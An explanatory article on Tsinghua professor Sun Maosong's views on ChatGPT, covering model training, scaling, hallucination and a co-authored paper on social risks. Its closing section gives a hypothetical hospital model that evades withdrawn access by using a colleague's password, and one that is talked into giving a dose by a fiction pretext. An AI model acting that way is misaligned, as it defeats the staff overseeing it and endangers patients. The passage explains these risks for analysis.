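# Sun Maosong on ChatGPT and the risks of large models, 2023 to 2026

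## Who Sun Maosong is and what record he has left

Sun Maosong (孙茂松) is a professor of computer science at Tsinghua University in Beijing. He works on natural language processing, the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with translating, searching and, increasingly, producing human language. Since early 2023, a few months after the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, he has told Chinese journalists and conference audiences what such systems can do, where they fail, what remains unknown about them and how China should respond.

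He joined the Tsinghua faculty as a lecturer in 1990, became a full professor in 2002 and headed the computer science department from 2007 to 2010, according to his Academia Europaea membership page, *Maosong Sun*. In 2018 he became executive vice dean of the university's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Academia Europaea, a learned society that covers all disciplines, elected him a foreign member in its informatics section in 2020. English versions of Chinese reports sometimes call the society the "European Academy of Sciences", which is a different body.

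Much of his research concerns problems specific to Chinese. Written Chinese has no spaces between words, so a program has to determine where each word ends before it can do much else with a text. The string 研究生命起源 means "to study the origin of life" when split as 研究 / 生命 / 起源, but splitting it after the third character produces nonsense about a graduate student's fate. In *中国AI，一条没断过的清华血脉* (2026), an article contributed to 钛媒体 about Tsinghua's place in Chinese AI, Chen Siwen describes Sun's segmentation system CSegTag as infrastructure for everyone who later worked on Chinese text. Sun has also worked on machine translation and on knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between named things. In 2015 his laboratory built Jiuge, a system that composes classical Chinese poetry, so he had worked with machine-written text for some seven years when ChatGPT appeared. He also developed XuetangX,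 Tsinghua's platform for free online courses, which Academia Europaea credited with 58.8 million registered learners in 2020.

He has long been highly regarded among Chinese researchers in the field. A profile from about 2018 on his group's website at Tsinghua University describes him as the earliest author from a mainland Chinese institution to publish at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (in 1998) and in the journal *Computational Linguistics* (in 2009). The association made him a fellow in 2022 for his contributions to the field in China. Pandaily's *Chinese Natural Language Processing Scholar Sun Maosong Selected as ACL Fellow 2022* reported that he was the only Chinese scholar among that year's eight fellows. He comments on ChatGPT as a senior specialist looking at another organisation's closed product.

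### Liu Zhiyuan and ModelBest

Sun's best-known link to industry is through Liu Zhiyuan (刘知远), who earned his doctorate at Tsinghua in 2011 and stayed on to teach there. LabIndex's *Zhiyuan Liu (刘知远)*, a third-party directory entry, lists Sun as Liu's doctoral adviser, as does Chen's article in 钛媒体. Neither is a strong source, but *Maosong Sun*, Sun's page in the field's main archive of papers, lists joint publications by the two men up to 2025.

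Liu is co-founder and chief scientist of ModelBest (面壁智能). Caixin Global's *ModelBest Begins Pre-IPO Tutoring as On-Device AI Competition Heats Up* (2026) reported that the company came out of the Tsinghua language-processing laboratory and formally started in August 2022. Headlines on the website of Sun's group at Tsinghua University call ModelBest a company "incubated by our group". ModelBest's main product is MiniCPM, a family of models small enough to run on a phone, car or robot without a connection to a data centre. 智东西's *中国最大端侧模型独角兽，启动IPO* (2026) reported that the company raised more than 5 billion yuan in the first half of 2026 and was valued at more than 20 billion yuan. In August 2026 it began the supervised preparation that Chinese rules require before a stock-market listing. A person close to the company told 财新网 that it hoped to list by the end of the year (*端侧模型企业面壁智能启动IPO辅导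 最新估值超200亿元*, 2026).

Liu holds about 6.8% of the shares, according to 中国基金报's *知名AI独角兽面壁智能，启动IPO* (2026). The largest holder is a limited partnership with 16.45%. The article does not list Sun as a shareholder, but it covers only some of the larger holders, so it doesn't show whether he has a stake.

The link is relevant to how one reads his advice to industry. Sun told Jin (2023), in *Basic Scientific Breakthroughs Are Key to LLM Development, AI Expert Says*, that Chinese developers should concentrate on applications for specific sectors. This suits a company with less computing power than OpenAI, and his former student ran research at one. A vertical model, which is built or adapted for a single industry, differs from an on-device model, but both let a firm avoid competing on size. Still, such advice was common in China that year, so a commercial motive isn't needed to explain Sun's. Zhang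 Huaping, a language-processing researcher at the Beijing Institute of Technology, also called for more custom models for specific fields in China Daily's *Is ChatGPT a high-tech breakthrough?*, an exchange among three academics.

### How a system like ChatGPT is made

A large model (大模型) is a neural network with billions of parameters, trained on very large amounts of data. Parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine the network's output for a given input. GPT-3, the OpenAI model from which ChatGPT descends, has 175 billion. 刘, 户 and colleagues (2023), in *大模型关键技术与未来发展方向*, a review of the technology, treat "large model" and "foundation model" as synonyms. Sun mostly uses the term to mean a large language model, which works on text.

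Training starts with next-word prediction. Software splits a huge collection of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and feeds them to the network one stretch at a time. For each position, the network computes a probability for every token that could come next. For example, given the first four characters of 床前明月光, the opening line of Li Bai's best-known poem, a good network puts most of its probability on the fifth, 光 ("light"). The training program measures the error as −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually appears in the text. The error is about 0.1 if p is 0.9, and about 4.6 if p is 0.01. The program then adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower the error, and repeats this over hundreds of billions of tokens. Nobody has to label the data by hand, because the correct token is already in the text.

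The model produced by this stage can continue any text, but it is a poor assistant. It may well respond to a question with more questions of the same sort, since lists of questions are common in its data. Developers therefore train it again, using the same prediction procedure on good replies that people have written to a wide range of requests. This second stage needs far less text than the first.

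Preference alignment follows: further training that uses human judgements of answers to make a model behave as people want. In the version used for ChatGPT, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model generates several answers to one request and people rank them. The developers train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score r such that the difference in scores predicts the human choice:

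P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of two points means people should choose A about 88% of the time. A reinforcement-learning program then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from the version trained on example answers. Without the penalty, training tends to produce odd texts that the reward model scores too highly.

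朱 and 刘 (2024), in *大型语言模型行业图谱*, a Tsinghua industry study, credit human feedback with gains that more parameters alone would not have brought. But the method optimises for what raters prefer, and raters can prefer a confident answer that is wrong. The model still works by choosing probable words, and Qin, Du and Chang (2024), in *Principles, Key Technologies and Emerging Trends of ChatGPT*, trace ChatGPT's factual errors to this. Sun has done research in this area himself. IIT Gandhinagar's *maosong sun*, a publication list, includes a paper he wrote with Liu and others on aligning a model with several objectives at once.

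### Scaling law and emergence

Two further terms recur whenever Chinese researchers discuss why these systems work. A scaling law is the observed regularity that a model's prediction error falls predictably as parameters, data and computing power grow. A common form is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the average prediction error, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and E the error that would remain however large the model, because language is never fully predictable. Researchers find the constants A, B, α and β by training many models of different sizes and fitting the curve. With α near one third, ten times as many parameters cut the second term by slightly more than half. The third term does not move at all, which is why developers enlarge model and data together. Computing power enters through the product of the two, since the number of calculations in training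 is roughly proportional to N times D.

The law is an empirical fit and doesn't explain why the curve has this shape. It predicts an average error, but not whether a model of a given size will be able to translate a contract or prove a theorem.

Emergence (涌现) is the apparently sudden appearance of an ability once a model passes a certain size or amount of training. For example, small models may fail almost every sum with long numbers, while a larger model of the same design may get most of them right. Researchers disagree about how sudden these jumps are, because the scoring method can produce them. Suppose a model's chance of getting each digit right rises smoothly with size from 50% to 90%. If a five-digit answer counts only when every digit is correct, the model's score rises from about 3% to 59%, which can look like a sudden jump on a chart even though the underlying improvement was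 gradual. This explains some cases, but it does not tell a developer in advance which abilities the next model will have.

ModelBest has built its business on a different law. According to 智东西, the company and a Tsinghua team proposed a "densing law" in 2024, under which the number of parameters needed to reach a given level of ability halves every 3.5 months. If that held for a year, a model about eleven times smaller would do the same work. The two laws are compatible, since one concerns how ability depends on size at a given moment and the other how quickly the size needed for a given ability shrinks, but they suggest different strategies for a company short of chips.

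### Why reporters went to language-processing professors

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. *ChatGPT 调研报告* (车, 杨 and colleagues, 2023), a report from the language-processing institute at Harbin Institute of Technology, recounted that the chatbot had a million active users within five days and a hundred million within two months. The report held that ChatGPT had shown a possible path to solving the central problem of language processing. In the exchange in China Daily, Jing Jiwu of the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences called ChatGPT progress rather than a revolution and warned of an investment bubble, while Zhang Huaping thought the research groundbreaking and its risks poorly studied. By spring 2023 China's internet regulator was consulting on rules for generative AI, which HKU Law discussed when it announced a public lecture.

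The press needed people who could explain ChatGPT, which dealt with language. Professors in Sun's field had spent their careers on translation, summarising and question answering as separate tasks, each with its own software, and now a single system did them all reasonably well. Some had also trained large language models themselves. Liu, for example, had led work on the Chinese models CPM-1 and CPM-2 before ChatGPT existed, according to LabIndex.

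Sun lectured on "ChatGPT and large models: lessons and reflections" on 16 March 2023. The organiser, 北京信息科学与技术国家研究中心 (2023), a national research centre for information science at Tsinghua, counted about 400,000 views online. A talk on AI security in the same series two weeks earlier had drawn 310,000, so attendance in the video meeting is a better sign of interest in Sun's lecture. About 80 people from inside and outside the university attended the security talk that way, and more than 940 attended Sun's. Some of their questions were about their own future, including how universities could study large models without the computing power, whether big companies would end up with a monopoly on the research, and whether academic work on translation and summarising was still worth doing.

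### The kinds of source and their weight

The traceable record of Sun's views since then is small and varied. The press interview is the most direct source, because he answers a reporter on a known date and the reporter attributes the views to him alone. But Jin's article is short and in English, and it quotes only one full sentence of Sun's, about competition for talent, and paraphrases the rest. It is good evidence of the positions he took, but not of how firmly he stated them or what qualifications he added.

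Chen Huimin, Liu and Sun had time to choose their words in *The Social Opportunities and Challenges in the Era of Large Language Models*, and readers can check the full argument. But the paper doesn't show which of them wrote which sentences. Chen, the first author, works at Tsinghua's School of Journalism and Communication. It is fair to assume that Sun was willing to sign the whole paper, but not to quote a line from it as his personal opinion.

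Organisers' reports of talks establish that Sun spoke, when, and on what subject, but often include little of what he said. The bulletin on the March 2023 lecture lists research, applications, training of students and ethics among the matters on which he offered "preliminary thoughts", but does not include the thoughts themselves. Misattribution is a risk here as well. In July 2023 Sun chaired a forum on basic science and AI at which the computer scientist Shen Xiangyang set out five open questions, including how intelligence relates to model size and what mechanism lies behind emergence. Tsinghua University's *The Basic Science and Artificial Intelligence Forum was Successfully Held* (2023) attributes those questions to Shen and no particular view to Sun, who led the discussion. The questions show what Sun was hearing in the same week as his interview with Jin.

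Promotional coverage of events, written for a host or sponsor, deserves the least weight. It can confirm that he appeared and what theme he chose, but the writer picks remarks that flatter the occasion and cuts doubts first. This caution applies particularly to his later appearances, including a talk in Wuzhen, a town in Zhejiang province, because an optimistic sentence in such coverage may reflect a change in Sun's opinion or only a change in who reported his remarks. A view is better supported if it also appears in an interview or a signed paper.

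## 2023: what ChatGPT can do, where it errs and why nobody can explain it

Sun's only traceable press interview about ChatGPT from 2023 appeared on the financial news site Yicai Global on 28 July, eight months after the chatbot's release. He said the launch had widened the gap between AI development in China and in the rest of the world. Chinese developers had since spent six months trying to catch up and had narrowed the gap somewhat, but he saw no qualitative change. He thought progress in large language models, in China and abroad, ultimately depended on a breakthrough in basic science, because it was still unclear how ChatGPT works. He added that even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had admitted to not knowing. Sun said that if researchers worked out the rules that large models follow and the mechanism behind ChatGPT, they would probably overcome the limits of existing models and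 could establish the theories and models of the next generation of AI.

Jin's article does not list those limits or mention hallucination, and it contains little on what ChatGPT can do, beyond implying that a product which widened the gap must be strong. Other Chinese academics were more specific that year. In the China Daily exchange, which Tsinghua University reposted, Tao Jianhua, a professor of automation at Tsinghua, accepted that ChatGPT could write articles, jokes and even poetry, but thought people should use it only as a reference, like a search engine. In *缺乏知识图谱构建能力的ChatGPT* (2023), the Fudan philosopher Xu Yingjin thought it could greatly speed up academic work and help plan a research project, provided an expert guided it.

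### What was unclear about ChatGPT

Jin gives no source for Altman's admission, but other evidence supports the point. *How AI Knows Things No One Told It*, an article from May 2023, described inventors who could not explain why their systems had abilities far beyond their training.

OpenAI's engineers knew the network's design, the training procedure and the value of every parameter. A network like GPT-3 performs about 350 billion multiplications and additions for each token it produces, roughly two per parameter, and a computer can record every one of them. But for most answers nobody could identify the part of the arithmetic that held a fact or carried out a step of reasoning, and nobody could predict from the parameters which questions the model would get wrong.

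Sun probably used "rules" to mean regularities such as the scaling law, which researchers can measure without examining the model's internals. The mechanism is what the parameters compute, and interpretability research tries to find this out. For example, a researcher might collect the numbers that one layer of the network produces for thousands of sentences, look for a pattern that appears whenever a sentence mentions a Tang poet, then alter the pattern and see whether the output changes as expected. If it does, the pattern is probably part of how the model handles Tang poets. A large model contains an enormous number of such patterns, and they interact.

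### The advice to China

Sun's recommendations followed at least partly from this diagnosis. He thought China's chances of catching up depended on basic science. He also said, "Competition in the forefront of the AI sector is the competition for talent." He called for vertical applications, but also asked developers to improve the models' basic capabilities. Jin ended the article with figures from the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China, which put China in the world's top five on 18 AI indicators, up from 15 a year earlier, but still behind the United States overall. The gains were mostly in talent, education, patents and institutions. Those are inputs, so the figures are compatible with Sun's view that the models themselves had not changed in kind.

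At the Summer Davos forum in Tianjin, Zhang Yaqin, head of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, said about 100 Chinese companies had entered generative AI in six months, according to Tsinghua University's *Progress in generative AI lauded*. Some had models for fields such as education and biological computing. Global Times' *Technical gap between China's AI large models with GPT-4 is narrowing* reported that by December the number of Chinese large language models had passed 130, or 40% of the world's total. These counts are little evidence of whether any of the models can do something new. Sun had also said in July that the gap was narrowing, but he sounded less cheerful than the headline.

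Yang Min, dean of computer science at Fudan University, told 新民周刊 (2024) that many so-called large models in China were domain-specific ones built on open-source foundations, and that China needed breakthroughs in foundation models, domestic computing hardware and the software to run it. This is a fair objection to the vertical strategy, since a company that adapts another's model inherits its weaknesses. Sun's call for better basic capabilities partly answers it. The two still differ over where most developers should put their effort, and Yang treats chips as central to a problem that Sun, in Jin's account, discussed without mentioning them.

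Basic science might not close the gap with OpenAI, because scientists publish their findings. If a Tsinghua group discovered why large models work, OpenAI could read the paper and apply it with more computing power. Sun's emphasis on talent partly answers this, because people who have made a discovery usually know more than they put in the paper. Science could also favour the poorer competitor if it showed how to get the same ability from less computation. Neither effect is certain, and the interview does not cover either.

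### How a model comes to name the wrong poet

A test from the same month shows the kind of error that a theory would have to explain. Shi Yong, who directs a Chinese Academy of Sciences research centre on data science, gave ChatGPT verse he had written himself and asked who the author was. ChatGPT named Wang Zhihuan, a Tang dynasty poet, and Lu Xun, the twentieth-century writer. Chen Bing (2023), who reported the test in 新民周刊's *当AI沾染人类恶习之后……*, does not specify whether Shi tried one poem twice or two poems. The article also reports that the AI, when asked whether Lu Xun and Zhou Shuren were the same person, answered that they were two different writers, though Lu Xun is Zhou's pen name. When the magazine's reporter asked for specialists in a certain field, it gave eight names at eight universities, but the universities had never heard of any of them.

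The error with the poem can occur without any fault in the software. The network receives the poem and the question, and computes a probability for each possible continuation. The table uses invented numbers and treats each name as a single token. The middle column is for Li Bai's famous poem beginning 床前明月光, and the right-hand column is for an unpublished poem like Shi's.

| Continuation of "The author of this poem is …" | Li Bai's poem | Shi Yong's poem |
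|---|---|---|
| Li Bai | 0.97 | 0.24 |
| Wang Zhihuan | 0.005 | 0.31 |
| Wang Wei | 0.005 | 0.17 |
| Lu Xun | 0.001 | 0.06 |
| "unknown to me" | 0.001 | 0.04 |
| Shi Yong | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| anything else | 0.018 | 0.18 |

The program then picks either the most likely continuation or one drawn at random in proportion to the probabilities. It will nearly always name the right poet for Li Bai's poem, because thousands of web pages print that poem next to his name. No such page exists for Shi's poem, but the probabilities must still add up to 1, so the network spreads them over the names that usually follow a question like this, those of poets who wrote in a similar style. With random drawing, Wang Zhihuan comes up about one time in three and Lu Xun about one time in seventeen, so a user who asks again may get another name in the same confident tone.

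The procedure is the same in both columns, and it never compares a name with a record of who wrote what. The model is right about Li Bai because the likely text happens to be true in that case. The World Economic Forum's *Here's Why You Can't Tell If ChatGPT Is Telling The Truth*, a short explanatory video, makes the same distinction between statistically likely sentences and verifiable truths. Xu argues in terms of logic that a person's store of knowledge has a line between what he knows and what he does not, whereas ChatGPT at most imitates such a store statistically and so has no clear line at which to stop.

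The first wrong word also affects the rest of the answer. Once "Wang Zhihuan" is part of the text, the network predicts what follows a statement that Wang Zhihuan wrote a poem, which may be a remark about Tang frontier verse. At a Beijing seminar covered by Ma Jun (2025) in 环球时报's *人工智能幻觉，怎么破？*, Shi Lin of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology explained that the model keeps choosing the most probable word but has no means of identifying the correct answer, so one error grows. Even without this effect, an answer with twenty separate facts, each 97% likely to be right, has only a 54% chance of being right throughout.

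Shi Lin counted such inventions as factual hallucinations. A model can also contradict its own earlier text or the user's document, which he called a failure of faithfulness. Systems that handle images can produce a picture that does not match the request.

Training can make a model guess more. Another speaker at the seminar compared the model to an exam candidate who is afraid to hand in a blank page. Suppose developers give a model one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average and a blank scores none, so a model tuned for this score should always guess. If a wrong answer loses k points, guessing raises the average score only when p is above k/(1 + k). With k = 3 the threshold is 75%, so a model that gave Wang Zhihuan a 31% probability would do better to leave a blank. This works only if the model's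 probabilities roughly match how often it is right, which is least likely on unfamiliar material.

### Hallucination since 2023

People already disagreed about whether hallucination could be fixed when Sun spoke to Jin. Four days later, O'Brien (2023) collected opinions on the question in *Tech experts are starting to doubt …*. Daniela Amodei, president of the AI company Anthropic, thought every model at the time hallucinated because models were designed to predict the next word, an explanation also given in Fortune China's translation of the report. Her company was working to reduce hallucination. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, thought it could not be fixed because the technology did not suit the uses people proposed for it.

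Developers have since added the checking step that prediction alone lacks. In retrieval-augmented generation, software first searches a collection of documents and gives the model the relevant passages, making it more likely to produce names that appear in them. This would have helped Shi Yong only if his poem had been in the collection. Shi Lin recommended retrieval, along with knowledge graphs, better training data and live checks against the web, but he thought that current designs could reduce hallucination but never fully eliminate it.

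Weak evidence from 2026 suggests that the problem remains serious. *大模型出现幻觉怎么办？* (紫牛新闻, 2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index for hallucination rates of 22% to 94% among mainstream models in specialised fields. The article promotes a product of the security company 360 and does not explain how the Index's researchers chose the questions or counted the errors. The range is too wide to show how often a typical user gets a false answer. At most, it suggests that the rate depends heavily on the model and the field.

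Meng Yasheng (2026), writing in 新华日报, describes one such error in *警惕“AI幻觉”陷阱*. A 67-year-old farmer in Anhui province asked an AI system how to deal with weeds and pests in his sesame, and had a drone spray what it recommended. The list included fomesafen, a herbicide for soybeans, and much of his ten-hectare crop withered overnight. Zhu Xufeng, dean of Tsinghua's school of public policy, had argued at the 2025 seminar that the harm from hallucination depends on where people use the model. The sesame case supports his view, since the same mistake in a quiz would have done no harm. It is also a warning about vertical applications, which are meant for sectors like agriculture.

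Some Chinese engineers want to add explicit rules. Deng Zhonghan, a chip designer and member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, still called hallucination and the lack of explanation basic problems of token prediction in October 2026. He told 张 (2026), in *中国工程院院士邓中翰：将CPU所承载的规则约束嵌入大模型底层，可减少AI幻觉*, that his team combines prediction on graphics chips with human knowledge and constraints on an ordinary processor, which blocks predictions that break the rules. He was describing his own product line and gave no error rates. Rules can exclude some answers, such as Wang Zhihuan as the author of a poem that mentions a telephone, but they cannot supply the name of an author whom nobody has recorded.

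### From an unknown mechanism to basic science

Set out in steps, Sun's argument runs as follows.

1. Existing large models have serious limits.
2. Nobody knows the rules they follow or the mechanism that makes ChatGPT work.
3. If researchers find these out, they will probably overcome the limits and be able to build the next generation of AI.
4. Basic science is therefore the ultimate key to progress, for China and for everyone else.

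The conclusion is stronger than the third step supports. In that step, understanding is sufficient for progress, but "ultimate key" suggests that it is necessary, meaning developers would get stuck without it. Jin's English translation has "as long as", which normally corresponds to the Chinese 只要 (sufficient) rather than 只有 (necessary). Sun may have distinguished the two more carefully in the original Chinese.

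If the argument is that better performance requires a full theory of why models work, it has fared badly. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a January 2025 brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), noted that the best AI systems solved around 30% of the puzzles in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, against 80% for people. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, a later version of the test, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. OpenAI reached that score by trial and error on a very large scale, without such a theory.

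It is also doubtful that explaining an error is enough to fix it. Researchers have understood in outline since at least 2023 why a next-word predictor invents authors, yet models still invent things. Sun could reply that this outline leaves out the mechanism. An engineer who knows that the model picks likely words still can't tell whether a particular answer rests on a stored fact or on a resemblance to Tang verse. If interpretability researchers could find a reliable internal difference between the two, a program could stop the second kind of answer before the user saw it.

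A better defence of Sun's position is that testing alone can't guarantee a model is safe. Suppose a developer tries a model on 1,000 questions and finds no dangerous answer. The true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, since a model with that rate would pass such a test about one time in twenty. At a million uses a day, that is up to 3,000 failures daily, and this limit holds only if users ask the same sort of questions as the testers did. More tests would lower the limit, but users could still ask other sorts of questions, and understanding how the model works might reveal which of those cause trouble. Ellie Pavlick of Brown University, in *How AI Knows Things No One Told It*, called it "ridiculous" to try to make these systems better or safer without understanding how they work. Over the next three years the systems did get better without that understanding. She still has a case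 about safety, and so does Sun, although he was talking about limits in general and mostly addressed unknown risks in later statements.

In December 2026 Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* announced that Anthropic's team was moving away from trying to fully explain neural networks, towards safety work that could produce results within 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. Translating a model's internal activity into readable text was going better, and Anthropic already used such tools as a basis for monitoring its models in production, though the team did not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence. One of the best-placed groups in the world has therefore set aside the full explanation Sun hoped for, at least for now, but has found practical uses for a partial one. This supports funding the research, but counts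 against treating a complete theory as the next step.

### Sun and the Chinese critics of language models

Sun's doubts in 2023 can look like part of a wider Chinese scepticism about large language models, which Hannas and colleagues documented. They quote leading scientists who doubt that such models alone will lead to general AI, meaning a system that matches people across most mental tasks. Zhu Songchun, director of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, is the bluntest, comparing China's achievements with large models to climbing Everest when the goal is the Moon. Tang Jie of Tsinghua, who has built several large models himself, thinks the scaling law is far from exhausted but does not guarantee general AI, and he expects brain research to provide useful ideas. Zheng Qinghua, president of Tongji University, complains that models do not detect their own errors or identify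 the causes. Shen Xiangyang regrets that the field has no clear understanding of what intelligence is, a concern close to the questions he raised at the forum Sun chaired in July 2023.

Sun is not among the scientists quoted, and his argument differs from theirs. Zhu wants to replace the approach, while Sun, in Jin's account, wanted to understand it and expected that understanding to lead to the next generation. Sun also does not tell Chinese companies to stop building large models.

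The brief needs some caution because it draws on public statements by about ten prominent people, several of whom run programmes that compete with language models for funding, and is not a survey of Chinese researchers. Some of the criticisms are also out of date, though the complaint about hallucination has held up better. Zhu's list of defects included a lack of mathematical reasoning, but in May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, an open problem in geometry since 1946, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*.

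Sun's name does appear once, in the brief's list of 24 papers given as examples of Chinese work on the shortcomings of large models. He is the last author, and Ding Ning the first, of a 2023 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence* on parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model to a new task by changing only a small share of its parameters or adding a few new ones. In one common method, developers leave a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters, nearly 17 million numbers, unchanged and train two thin grids of 4,096 by 8, whose product they add to it. The two grids contain about 65,500 numbers, or 0.4% of the original. The method makes large models cheaper to adapt and gives little reason to abandon them. It also gives a hospital or law firm without OpenAI's budget a practical way to get its own model. This fits the advice on vertical applications that Sun gave Jin four months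 later and, according to *Tsinghua's Sun Maosong*, repeated at the MEET2026 conference.

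## 2023 and 2024: unknown risks, control and effects on society

The fullest discussion of large models and society that carries Sun's name is *The Social Opportunities and Challenges in the Era of Large Language Models*, by Chen and colleagues. The *Journal of Computer Research and Development*, a Chinese journal, received the paper on 23 August 2023 and, after a revision in February, printed it in its fifth issue of 2024. The paper's views mostly date from the summer of 2023. Many of its web references were accessed on 28 July, the day Jin's interview with Sun appeared, and the printed paper still treats China's rules on generative AI as a draft, though the regulator had issued the final text that July. A note at the end credits Chen with choosing the topic and writing the paper, and Liu and Sun with helping to plan it, advising on it and revising it. The views are therefore those of all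 three, but the wording is mainly Chen's.

### How the three authors describe large models

Chen and colleagues use "large" to refer to data as well as parameters. They compare the 20 gigabytes of text used to train BERT, a Google model from 2018, with the 45 terabytes collected for GPT-3 two years later. OpenAI filtered that collection down to about 570 gigabytes before training, so the increase in training data was closer to thirtyfold than two-thousandfold.

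They divide the history into three stages. The first starts in 2017 with the Transformer, a network design from Google that suits the parallel arithmetic of graphics chips. Developers then trained such networks in two ways. BERT learns to predict a hidden word from the words on both sides, while GPT learns to predict each word from the words before it. The paper's example is 清华大学是中国最好的大学之一。 ("Tsinghua is one of the best universities in China."). Hiding one word in this sentence gives BERT one exercise, while GPT gets eight, one for each word and one for the full stop. They think this is why GPT learned faster and was easier to scale up.

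Many of these exercises have more than one suitable answer, but the program accepts only the word in the original text. After "Tsinghua is China's best …", for example, that word is 大学 ("university"), so the program marks 高校 and 学府 as wrong, although both would fit. But other sentences in the data use those words, so over hundreds of millions of examples the network learns to give every suitable word some probability.

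GPT-3, in 2020, added the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the user's request. A user could write "university => 大学" and two more such pairs, then "Tsinghua =>", and the model would translate the last word. OpenAI trained eight versions, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and the larger ones did much better with few examples or none. The paper presents this as a change in kind, though how sudden such a change looks depends partly on the scoring. The last stage is ChatGPT, which OpenAI also trained on program code, instructions and human ratings. Chen, Liu and Sun think that a model that has learned to follow instructions is still liable to repeat the prejudice and malice in its data. They credit the human ratings, which rewarded helpful, harmless and honest answers, with making ChatGPT more reliable.

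### Four opportunities

The paper organises its social half around an idea from the British media scholar Brian Winston. Winston's idea is that social needs speed up the adoption of a technology, while society restrains whatever in it could overturn existing arrangements.

Chen and colleagues expect individuals to have a general information assistant that reads widely and summarises on request. They think it could narrow the gap between people who are good at finding information and people who are not. That is possible, but they offer no evidence for it. The gap could also widen, because someone who already knows a subject is better able to notice a wrong answer.

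In science, they expect models to search the literature, process data and suggest hypotheses. They also hope that social scientists could run experiments in simulated societies and that governments could try out policies there. Researchers at Stanford and Google had put 25 characters driven by a language model into a virtual town, where the characters spread news and organised group activities. But the characters learned their behaviour from text. If a ministry tested a new tax on them, it would find out how people in texts tend to react to taxes, which may be a poor guide to what shopkeepers in Hunan would do.

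Their forecast for industry is close to Sun's advice on vertical applications. A few companies with enough staff, data and computing power would train foundation models and sell access to them, and firms in law, medicine or retail would combine these models with their own data. The paper also acknowledges that this would leave very few companies in control of the underlying models, a drawback that Jin's article left out.

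The last opportunity is for the state, whose officials could use models to gather information, draft documents and answer the public. The paper notes that Singapore and Cambodia had begun to use ChatGPT in government offices. Models could also monitor opinion abroad and produce material that presents China's case to foreign audiences.

### Four challenges

The paper lists information pollution first. Models produce false statements, especially in fields such as law and medicine, and users can get them to produce harmful content despite their built-in rules. As such text becomes cheaper to produce and more convincing, regulators will find it harder to manage.

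Chen and colleagues discuss jobs and ownership together, as part of the distribution of social power. They cite OpenAI's estimate that about 80% of American workers could see at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and about 19% at least half. The study counted a task as affected if a model could halve the time it took, so the figures don't predict how many people will lose their jobs. Chen and colleagues are more worried that organisations with data and computing power would benefit most, and warn that earlier shifts of this kind led to unrest, as when the Luddites attacked textile machinery in nineteenth-century England.

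The legal and ethical problems include copyright, privacy, academic honesty and liability for harm. *Nature* and *Science* had already refused to accept ChatGPT as a co-author. The paper lists these problems without settling any of them. For example, it doesn't specify whether the developer or the hospital should pay when a model's advice injures a patient.

The fourth challenge, ideological security, reflects Chinese official concerns most directly. The leading models came from American companies and learned mainly from English, so they could reproduce the political assumptions in that text or a slant added on purpose. Foreign governments could also use them for propaganda, and Chinese users might disclose sensitive data. The authors count China's use of models to monitor opinion and write persuasive material as an opportunity, but the same use by a hostile government as a threat. They propose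 no limit that would apply to both.

### Channelling instead of blocking

Bans on ChatGPT were spreading when Chen and colleagues wrote their paper. They regard the bans as temporary decisions, made while nobody could yet estimate or bear the risks. They recommend 以疏代堵, "channelling instead of blocking", an image from flood control. In their view, technical specialists should work with experts in ethics and law on rules for developers and users. Developers should also build tests for ethical and ideological risks, constraints inside the models, and defences that recognise malicious attacks. For workers, they recommend training in the use of AI and an education that strengthens critical thinking and creativity.

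The authors also want China to develop basic models and good data faster, so that it soon controls a model comparable to ChatGPT. In the longer run, they expect progress from combining what networks learn from data with explicit rules and knowledge.

This is a sensible programme for risks that people can already describe. It is weaker on unknown risks, because people can only test for failures they have thought of. The paper also lacks a stopping rule. It mentions that OpenAI spent six months making GPT-4 safer and more reliable after training ended in August 2022, but it doesn't say what a developer should do if six months isn't enough.

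### What "uncontrollable" can mean

None of Sun's traceable statements from these two years describes AI as 不可控 ("uncontrollable"). The bulletin on his March 2023 lecture mentions ethics only as a topic. In the joint paper, 可控 ("controllable") occurs only in 自主可控, an official phrase for technology that China can build and run without foreign suppliers. A model could meet that standard and still behave in ways its developers did not want.

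The Chinese debate uses "uncontrollable" for at least three problems. Suppose a hospital has a model that answers patients' messages and books appointments.

- **Unpredictable output.** Nobody can guarantee in advance that the model's next answer will be correct, even if it was right yesterday.
- **Unreliable steering.** The developer has trained the model never to recommend a dose, but it does so for a patient who claims to be writing a novel about a nurse.
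- **Action against human direction.** Staff withdraw the model's access to the booking system, and it finds a colleague's password and carries on.

A weak model's output can be unpredictable, but checking its answers may be enough to make it safe. A system would need considerable ability to act against human direction on a dangerous scale, and checking its answers does little to prevent this if it acts before anyone reads them.

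RealAI is a security company that came out of the Tsinghua institute where Sun is executive vice dean. In May 2023, RealAI's Zhang Weiqiang told the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Daily that even a model's developers could not accurately predict its output. He attributed this to a technical defect and saw no sign of self-awareness. The company had also made Meta's image model SAM fail by adding a few inputs designed to mislead it. RealAI sells protection against such faults, so it has an interest in finding them.

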